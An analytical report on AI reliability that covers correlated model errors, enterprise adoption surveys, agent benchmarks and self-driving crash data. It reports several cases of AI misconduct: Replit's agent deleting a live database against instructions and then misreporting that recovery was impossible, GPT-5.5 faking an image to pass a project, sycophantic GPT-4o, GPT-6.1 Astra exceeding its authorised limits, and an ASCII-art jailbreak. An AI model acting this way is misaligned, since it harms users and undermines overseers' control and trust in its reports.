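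For the most dangerous jobs, we can't simply multiply two programs' failure rates as if the programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli argue in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates. Showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as many runs as showing that one program almost never fails. A backup may therefore make the system safer, but it doesn't shorten the test needed to prove it.

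### Mistakes that models share

Coding agents from different companies made the same geometric mistake, and models share mistakes in other kinds of work too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A firm that looks for errors by comparing two models' answers will miss those where both models give the same wrong answer.

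Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a second leading model may therefore add less protection as models improve.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Accuracy matters because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions, so they agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. The result is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The researchers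 sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group.

They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as the judge. When the large model Qwen2.5-72B graded answers, it marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent. The pattern held for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy, and it wasn't limited to models from the judge's own family.

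Some of the measured overlap may come from wrong answer keys in the benchmarks. If a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error, and such cases make up a larger part of the remaining "errors" as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question on which four models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The paper also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but this involved only 12 questions and could be due to chance.

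The newest figures come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was wrong about 8 percent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, a second judge would repeat about 60 percent of the first one's errors. A coin toss would repeat only half, but it would also contradict half of the first judge's correct choices, compared with about 4 percent for a second model. A second leading model is therefore useful mainly because it raises few false alarms, and it would still miss most of the first one's errors.

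Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Because their errors overlap, the three leading models' votes contain about as much evidence as the votes of 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provided about as much as 3.5. These figures don't predict how often the majority is right. Counting every vote as separate evidence can still mislead a buyer. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, it made one system seem significantly better than another when a sounder test found no significant difference.

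Different models don't always fail together. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), errors on 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90 within one group of leading models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence that Claude's and Gemini's errors would be independent on other work.

Forecasting gives a more extreme result. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. The models may be less alike than this suggests, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who said 50 percent every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

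### One fault in thousands of copies

Errors can coincide across firms that use the same model, as well as between checkers working on the same case. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. An insurer that covers all of them would pay $10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, it will have to pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the firms run the same model and can only fail together, it will usually pay nothing, but about once a century it will owe $1 billion.

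The average loss is the same whether the firms fail independently or together, and past claims may not reveal which is happening. If the firms can only fail together, the chance of seeing no claims in 50 years is about 61 percent. If they fail independently, a single year with no failures among the 1,000 firms is enough, by the rule of three, to put the yearly risk below 0.3 percent. If they fail together, that year counts as only one observation and rules out almost nothing. The insurer can limit how much it will pay in total for failures of any one model, provided it knows which model each customer uses.

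Regulators face a similar difficulty because an AI may harm fewer patients per year than doctors do, yet cause far more harm on its worst day. When one hospital has trouble, others can take its patients, but not if the same fault affects all of them at once. There may also be too few trained people to take over from every copy of the AI at the same time.

Ordinary software has already failed in many places at once. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, although CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half. An AI update can change behaviour just as widely without crashing anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw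 it three days later.

Attackers can also make many copies of a model fail together. Schneier and Sanders mention researchers who got a language model to answer dangerous questions by writing them in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), a trick that no person would fall for. A con artist has to fool each bank clerk separately, but someone who finds a trick that works on a model can use it on every bank that relies on that model.

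Shared errors can also harm individuals without causing a disaster. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use AI to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Comparing the models with random ranking exaggerates the effect, because human recruiters would often agree on the weakest applicants too. But an applicant whom the models misjudge will have trouble finding a firm that will interview her.

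### Faults that only need fixing once

Shared faults have an advantage, because one report can lead to a repair in every copy. Suppose a fault affects one case in 100,000. A clerk who handles 10,000 cases a year will meet such a case about once in ten years and may never learn that she got it wrong. A thousand copies of an AI, each handling as many cases, will together meet about 100 a year, the first probably within a week or two. If someone notices the third error and the developer corrects the model before the fourth, the fault will have caused three errors. A thousand clerks with the same misconception would together go on making about 100 errors a year until someone retrained them.

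This works only if someone notices the error, firms report it to the developer, and the developer can correct it without creating new faults. Aviation does these things well, because investigators publish the causes of crashes and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of a type. Firms that use AI may prefer not to disclose their errors. Language models are also harder to repair than most software, since retraining a model to fix one mistake can change its other answers.

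People share misconceptions too, so replacing a workforce with one model doesn't always replace varied errors with uniform ones. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Spiro compared the topics on which models were biased with those on which human forecasters were biased before ChatGPT existed, and found a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. That result is based on five categories of question and could be due to chance. A fair assessment of AI's shared errors would also measure how often the people it replaces make the same mistakes as each other.

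### Reducing the overlap

Using models from different companies is the most obvious way to reduce shared errors, but the evidence that it works is modest. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, voting achieved about a quarter of its possible gain, and mixing models raised that to 44 percent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, however, the errors of leading models from different companies overlapped about as much as those of three Gemini models.

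Combining strong and weak models reduced the overlap more, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading judges and those of small open-weight judges. But adding weak judges brings in more mistakes as well as new information, and it did not always improve accuracy. On the 400 pairs, a vote among six leading and five small judges was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, about the safety of responses, the mixed group did better, at 71.3 percent compared with 68 percent.

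Varying the instructions is easier but seems to help less. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, mixing three styles of prompt captured 44 percent of the possible gain, compared with 42 percent for one style.

Knowing which companies made two AIs is a poor guide to whether their errors coincide, so a firm should measure the overlap on its own work. It can collect the first AI's known errors and count how many the second AI fails to catch. If the second misses 12 out of 40, the estimated overlap is 30 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent. Measuring the overlap gets harder as the first AI improves, because finding 40 errors by a system that is 99.9 percent reliable takes about 40,000 checked cases.

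Checks that don't use AI, like a rule check on the moves in the million-step puzzle, are the best protection where they are possible. A program that adds up an invoice doesn't depend on what a language model learned in training, so the two have little reason to fail on the same invoice. But the check is no longer independent if the same AI writes it, because the AI may build in the same misunderstanding. Unclear instructions can also make the AI and the check fail together. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a specification that was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and a person writing a check from the same document could have misread it too.

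A firm can also stop the work when its systems disagree. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two programs control the wing flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turn red when two programs disagree. This approach works without anyone knowing which program is right, but it can't catch an error that both programs make, and it suits only jobs that can be stopped safely.

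Releasing updates in phases limits how many copies a new fault can reach. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike said it would send the kind of update that caused it to a small group of customers first. This method works for common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose a firm that handles ten million cases a year gives an update 1 percent of its work for a week, or about 1,900 cases. If the update gets one more case in 100 wrong than the previous version, it will make about 19 extra errors. A fault that affects one case in 100,000 has only about a 2 percent chance of appearing that week.

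The firm also has to measure the right thing during the trial. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. To guard against rare faults, the firm can keep some copies on the old version for several months. If the new version fails, the firm then has a working system to return to, and the fault won't have reached every customer at once.

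## What company pilots and deployed agents show

If reliability largely decides when AI takes over high-stakes work, we would expect firms to adopt AI quickly where errors do little harm or are easy to catch, and slowly elsewhere. Many managers and consultants instead say adoption is slow because firms struggle to connect AI to old software, lack clean data, find the running costs too high, or haven't reorganised their work to benefit from it.

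We can tell these explanations apart by asking whether the firm would have kept the AI if its answers had always been right. A law firm that dropped an assistant for inventing cases would have, but a firm that couldn't connect the assistant to its customer database would still have dropped it.

Most of the evidence on this question is indirect. Surveys show how many managers report a problem, but those managers may be wrong about its cause. Case reports explain how one deployment went wrong, though journalists tend to pick dramatic cases. Usage data show what people do with AI but not why.

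### The 95 percent figure

The best-known figure about AI pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which claims that 95 percent of organisations get no return from generative AI, despite $30 to $40 billion of spending. The report is by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Technology shares fell after news of the report, though a column in Fortune (2025) argued that investors had misread it as a verdict on AI as a whole.

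Between January and June 2025, the MIT researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Estrada (2025), whose article brought the report to wide attention, gave different counts, including 150 interviews.

Sources also describe the other 5 percent differently. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying 5 percent of integrated pilots are "extracting millions in value" while the rest have no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada wrote that 5 percent of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth. According to Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60 percent of organisations evaluated enterprise-grade AI systems, 20 percent piloted one, and 5 percent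 put one into production.

By those last figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the system, so 75 percent of pilots stalled. The 95 percent figure is higher because it also counts organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT did better. More than 80 percent of organisations tried them and about 40 percent deployed them, which is roughly half of those that tried them.

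The sample is also small for such a precise claim. Five percent of 52 organisations is fewer than three, and if three had succeeded, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 percent. The researchers counted a tool as successful if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so the result depends on what people remembered and chose to say. The researchers didn't compare these tools with other kinds of software project, many of which also stall. A firm that spends $50,000 to learn that a tool doesn't suit it may have made a good decision, but it counts as a failure here.

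The researchers also measured official projects, but much AI use at work is unofficial. According to another Fortune article (2025), they found that staff at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. These staff evidently found the chatbots reliable enough for tasks where they could judge the answers themselves.

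Rossman Partners' summary lists brittle workflows, poor learning from context, and a bad fit with the way people work as the causes of failure. The researchers emphasise learning: most tools don't remember feedback or adapt to the firm. This explanation overlaps with the reliability argument, so it isn't clear evidence against it. If a clerk corrects a tool on Monday and it makes the same mistake on Tuesday, the clerk would call the tool unreliable, even though the researchers would call this a learning problem. The project also develops technology for agents, so it has an interest in concluding that better-designed agents are the answer.

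### More agents, the same profits

McKinsey's annual survey is larger and its questions are narrower. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, collected in May and June 2026. McKinsey uses "scaling" to mean extending a tool across a firm after the pilot stage.

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is scaling AI of any kind | 38% | 44% |
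| Firm is scaling agents in at least one function (revenue above $1 billion) | 27% | 40% |
| Firm is scaling agents in at least one function (smaller firms) | about 22% | 22% |
| AI has had some positive effect on operating profit | about 37% | 37% |
| AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit and has brought "significant" value | about 6% | 6% |

The 40 percent figure shows that large firms are moving beyond pilots quickly, but it includes firms that are scaling agents in only one department. Across firms of all sizes, no more than 12 percent of respondents were scaling agents in any given business function.

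Flat profits don't show that the agents were unreliable. If a firm makes $100 million a year, an agent that saves it $500,000 raises profit by half a percent, too little to distinguish from normal variation. The respondents were also describing their own firms from memory, and about 44 percent of those who answered questions about their personal use of AI were top executives, who may not know what happens in daily operations. Eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but people can be badly wrong about this, as the developers in METR's trial were.

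Tinkoff and colleagues favour an organisational explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful firms had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. One of the researchers, Tara Balakrishnan, writes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. This is plausible, but McKinsey sells advice on reorganisation, only 92 respondents were in the successful group, and well-run firms may do better with AI for reasons unrelated to redesign.

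One in five respondents said that running costs had limited their firm's use of AI. This is partly a reliability problem, because firms can pay for more accuracy by running a model several times and taking the most common answer. A firm that can't afford to do so may report the problem as cost. Gartner, a research company, predicted in June 2025 that firms would cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls, according to PPC Land. Whether risk controls are strong enough depends on how often agents go wrong.

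The US Census Bureau asks American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026 show that the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their firm regularly used AI, but 36 percent of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, while most American firms have only a few employees. The Census figure is the better guide to how many firms use AI. Both surveys count a bakery that writes its newsletter with a chatbot the same as a bank with thousands of agents, so neither measures how much work AI does without supervision.

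### What the builders of agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they had put them into use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 responses to an online survey. Their main results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so each received fewer than 86 answers.

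Sixty-eight percent of these agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent take fewer than five. Stopping early lets a person catch errors before they build up. The teams also limited the number of steps because the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs took too much time.

When the researchers asked for the biggest challenge, 11 of 29 respondents (38 percent) chose "core technical performance", far more than chose governance or compliance. The researchers conclude that reliability is the main bottleneck, but the sample is small and the category also includes speed, scale and computing resources. Someone whose voice assistant replied too slowly would have chosen it too. Another category combined connecting to old systems with testing whether the agent works. The ranking can't separate reliability from integration because each category contains some of both.

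Seven of the 20 teams interviewed couldn't test their agents thoroughly and relied on experts to review the output while they built tests from scratch. Five found that errors became more common as tasks got more complex, especially when an agent had to combine different kinds of data. Five had trouble fitting agents into old systems with their own security and compliance rules. Some teams had more than one of these problems.

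A perfectly accurate model would eliminate the errors on complex tasks but not the trouble with old systems. It might not help the seven teams that lacked tests, because they couldn't measure their agents' accuracy and so wouldn't know it was perfect. What holds these teams back is a lack of evidence that their agents are reliable, which could last for months after the agents had become good enough.

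One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. A second AI scores its confidence in each answer, and the team sends the low-scoring cases to experts along with a random sample of the others. The team learns of some mistakes only when the insurer's decision costs money or delays a patient's care.

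Better models don't always solve these problems. Some teams built their instructions and tests around the behavior of one model, and upgrading to a newer one broke the agent, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one. Most teams also gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it make its own plan. They gave up some capability to keep control, as expected from the reliability argument.

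The study can't show why other firms have no agents, because the researchers found their interviewees through their own networks and surveyed people who were already building agents. Firms that gave up or never started are missing. Most of the agents also serve a firm's own employees or support an expert who makes the final decision. The study is strong evidence that firms heavily restrict the agents they deploy, but much weaker evidence of how many firms would deploy them in riskier jobs if they could.

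Ordinary users also worry about errors. Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in a survey of more than 80,000 people that Anthropic published in 2026. But most of these people had already chosen to use AI, and their worry doesn't show that they used it less.

### Whole projects from start to finish

Firms' reports leave out how good the AI is. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, measured this by giving AI agents paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including 3D models, floor plans, advertisements, data analysis and web apps. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

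For each project, three trained evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The increase is a doubling about every three months, which can't continue because two more doublings would exceed 100 percent. The newest model is well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which came second with 21.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, which came third with 20.8 percent. The sample is only 240 projects, so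 the best model's true rate could plausibly be from 35 to 48 percent.

An AI that succeeds 41 percent of the time has about a quarter of a nine of reliability, yet it may already be worth paying for. A client could let the AI try first, check the result, and hire a freelancer if it isn't good enough. This saves the freelancer's fee 41 percent of the time, so on a $200 project the AI's attempt and the check together have to cost less than about $83. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. An attempt that used the full $150 would pay off only on projects worth more than about $360, even if checking were free.

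The test also produced evidence against a simple version of the compounding argument. If each step carried its own chance of failure, longer projects should fail more often, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. AI may fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish in a few minutes some coding that would take a person hours. Human hours may be a poor measure of how many steps an AI has to get right. But the result suggests that many failures come from kinds of work the models can't do rather than from small mistakes.

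Scale Labs' analysis of failed projects, mostly by earlier agents, found failures of both ability and care. The work was poor in 45.6 percent of the projects, which usually means the agent lacked ability. In 35.7 percent something was missing, such as part of a video, and 17.6 percent had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. In 14.8 percent the parts were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape between drawings. Some projects failed in more than one way. A more careful agent could have avoided many of the missing and broken files.

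An AI judge was bad at spotting these failures. The Center for AI Safety built the judge to open project files and decide whether a client would accept the work, then adjusted it to match human judgements of older models' work. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent, so people had rejected at least 65 percent of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice. A firm that relied on such a judge to supervise its agents would have missed similar failures, and its clients would have found them.

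High scores on the test wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. The test leaves out work that requires talking to the client, and Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are well defined and self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

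*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a One Useful Thing post based on using the new model before its release, suggests that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. This is one enthusiastic user's impression. If it is right, counting errors will capture less and less of the difference between an AI and an expert.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. These findings don't show whether clients had stopped hiring people for tasks that AI can now do, because the total amount of work may grow while some kinds disappear. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products create work.

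### Klarna, Replit and GPT-6.1 Astra

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and resolved a typical request in under two minutes instead of 11.

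In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept using its AI assistant, although many commentators treated the recruiting as proof that AI had failed at customer service. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million.

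All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of the period. Even so, the outcome resembles the routing in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, with AI handling the routine questions and people handling the rest. Errors in this job usually do little harm, because a customer who gets a bad answer about a refund can ask again. Klarna's difficulty also went beyond the error rate, since an assistant can be right about the refund policy and still leave an upset customer wanting to talk to a person.

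Replit's coding agent caused more sudden harm. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app. On the ninth day, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating the databases that people use for development from the live ones. This protected customers without making the agent more accurate. An agent that gives a harmful command once in 10,000 and runs 10,000 commands a month has a 63 percent chance of giving at least one harmful command that month. Reducing that chance to 1 percent by improving the agent alone would take about two more nines of reliability. If the agent has no access to the live database, the same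 commands can't delete it. People kept using the product after the scandal, and in September Replit said that its annualised revenue had reached $150 million.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear case of unreliability delaying an AI system. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. The stated reason was that, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI already had the customers, distribution and computing power for a release.

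It is hard to work out a required level of reliability from this case because the reports don't give the rate at which the model exceeded its limits or the rate OpenAI would have accepted. The delay may also have been short, since Hong was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model to millions of users, where the same fault could appear everywhere at once. A hospital or bank that uses the model for a single job might not need it to be as reliable as OpenAI does.

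### Why coding agents spread first

Coding agents are the main counterexample to the claim that AI must be highly reliable before firms adopt it. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 31 percent of large firms are scaling them, and that 32 percent of all respondents said their firm had decided not to buy a software product because it could build one with such tools. Firms did this even though the agents still made many mistakes. Scale AI reports that programming was among the kinds of work the best models often got wrong in the Remote Labor Index.

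The two findings are compatible because the test gives the AI one unsupervised attempt, whereas a developer sees the code as the agent writes it, runs it, and asks for changes. Compilers and tests catch many of the remaining errors within minutes, and the developer can undo almost any change because the project keeps every earlier version. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe coding as a rare case where agents get such quick checks. Only one of the 20 teams they studied lets an agent explore freely, and that agent works in an isolated environment where automatic tests check its changes before they reach a real system.

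Human review is only part of the explanation. At the software company described earlier, where AI came to write about 90 percent of the pull requests, people reviewed a falling share of them, yet the company didn't undo changes more often. Automatic tests and easy reversal may protect the company more than reviewers do, at least from faults that show up quickly.

Coding has other advantages that make it a weak test of the reliability argument. Its files are text that a language model can read, its tools already accept typed commands, and its customers are programmers who can connect the AI themselves. AI companies have also trained their models heavily on code. Coding agents would probably spread first even if only ease of integration mattered.

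A better comparison keeps the firm, software and data the same and changes only what the AI may do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed a team whose agent investigates faults in live computer systems. The agent can read what it needs and write a bug report, but an engineer has to make the repair. Another team's agent recommends repairs, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. In both cases the firm has already done most of the integration and could save more labour by letting the agent act. Old software, missing data and resistance to change do not easily explain its choice not to.

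## Self-driving cars as a precedent

Engineers have spent about 40 years trying to automate driving, and regulators have made companies report many of their failures. Karpathy got his idea of a march of nines from this work. The record is long enough to test that idea, at least for one high-stakes job.

### From demonstration to service

The Carnegie Mellon truck drove itself in 1986. In 1995, two researchers from the same university crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98 percent of the 2,850 miles, or 1.7 nines if we count the miles it steered. The researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Karpathy took his faultless ride in about 2014. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, 25 years after the minivan's trip.

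By 2023, Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled, had about 400 robotaxis in San Francisco. That October, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

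Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by the end of October 2026 (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) uses Bloomberg's figures to list more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. In September, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). If its cars in other states were as busy, the national total would be about 600,000 a week, up from just over 400,000 in February.

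### What disengagement reports measure

California makes companies that test self-driving cars report their *disengagements*, the times when the software failed or the safety driver had to take over. The table uses the figures that Waymo, and Google before it, reported to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles for cars with a safety driver.

| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement | Nines per mile |
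|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | 5,100 | 3.7 |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 3.7 |
| 2018 | 11,200 | 4.0 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 4.1 |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 4.5 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 17,100 | 4.2 |
| 2023 | 17,300 | 4.2 |

Waymo's reported reliability rose by 1.4 nines in five years and then fell by more than half a nine in one. But by then Waymo had moved much of its testing from the suburbs to San Francisco, where driving is harder. The reports also leave out paid driverless service, so as the company improved, the driving it trusted most disappeared from the figures.

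A disengagement does not always mean that the car would have crashed. For the first report, Google replayed drivers' interventions in simulation and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of the 341 disengagements. That is one likely collision in about 33,000 miles, or 4.5 nines per mile, compared with 3.1 if every disengagement counts as a failure.

Companies have some freedom to decide which interventions count, and they test on different roads, so rankings by disengagement rate mean little. Baidu ranked first in 2019, with six disengagements in 108,000 miles. In 2020 Cruise reported one every 28,500 miles, almost the same rate as Waymo, but Cruise lost its permits three years later.

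### Crashes per mile and per ride

Crash data are a better measure because they record harm. Waymo publishes its crashes alongside an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no driver. Compared with that estimate, they had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had an estimated 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

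In California between July and September 2026, cars drove 33.3 million miles for 4.08 million rides, or 8.2 miles per ride, according to Hubbard's figures. Cars had nobody aboard for almost half of those miles. The table uses this California distance to convert crash rates from all cities to rides, so the last column is approximate.

| Event | Per million miles | Nines per mile | Nines per ride |
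|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car stops for remote help (California) | 4,900 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Waymo collision of any kind (California) | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Injury crash, human drivers | 3.77 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Injury crash, Waymo | 0.67 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Serious-injury crash, human drivers | 0.21 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Serious-injury crash, Waymo | 0.01 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Waymo's cars stop for remote help about four times in every 100 rides, so by that measure they have 1.4 nines of reliability per ride. They are in a serious crash about once in 11 million rides, which is seven nines. Without help, most of the stopped cars would probably have been stuck rather than crashed, so remote staff don't deserve credit for the whole difference. But the difference shows how a system that often can't finish a job alone may still do it safely if it notices in time that it needs help.

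Some of Waymo's remaining crashes may be hard to prevent. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up about half of its injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault. If most of these rear-end crashes involve people driving into its cars, better software will reduce them only by making the cars easier for other drivers to anticipate.

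### RAND's mileage calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

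This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the true death rate to within 20 percent, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them to the public.

Waymo's fleet is now much larger than the one RAND imagined. At four million miles a week, it covers 275 million miles in 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 42 years. Waymo has driven 271 million miles in total, just short of RAND's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven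 far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

Waymo's total of 271 million miles also combines all its software versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. As with other AI systems, there is much less evidence for the current version than the total suggests.

Waymo removed its safety drivers on far less evidence than this. In October 2020 it reported 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area with drivers and 65,000 without. The cars had 47 collisions, 29 of them in simulations of what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened, and Waymo judged that none was likely to cause a severe injury. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of severe crashes below about one in two million miles. The current human benchmark for Phoenix is one in ten million, so Waymo couldn't have shown statistically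 that its cars were as safe as people. It had to rely on simulation, engineering tests and starting in a place where driving was easy.

Waiting for proof also has a downside. A later RAND study, which Waymo cites, found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This follows from the break-even rule if we count lives instead of money. The case for early release is weaker if an early accident turns the public or regulators against the technology, as happened to Cruise.

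### Objections to the human comparison

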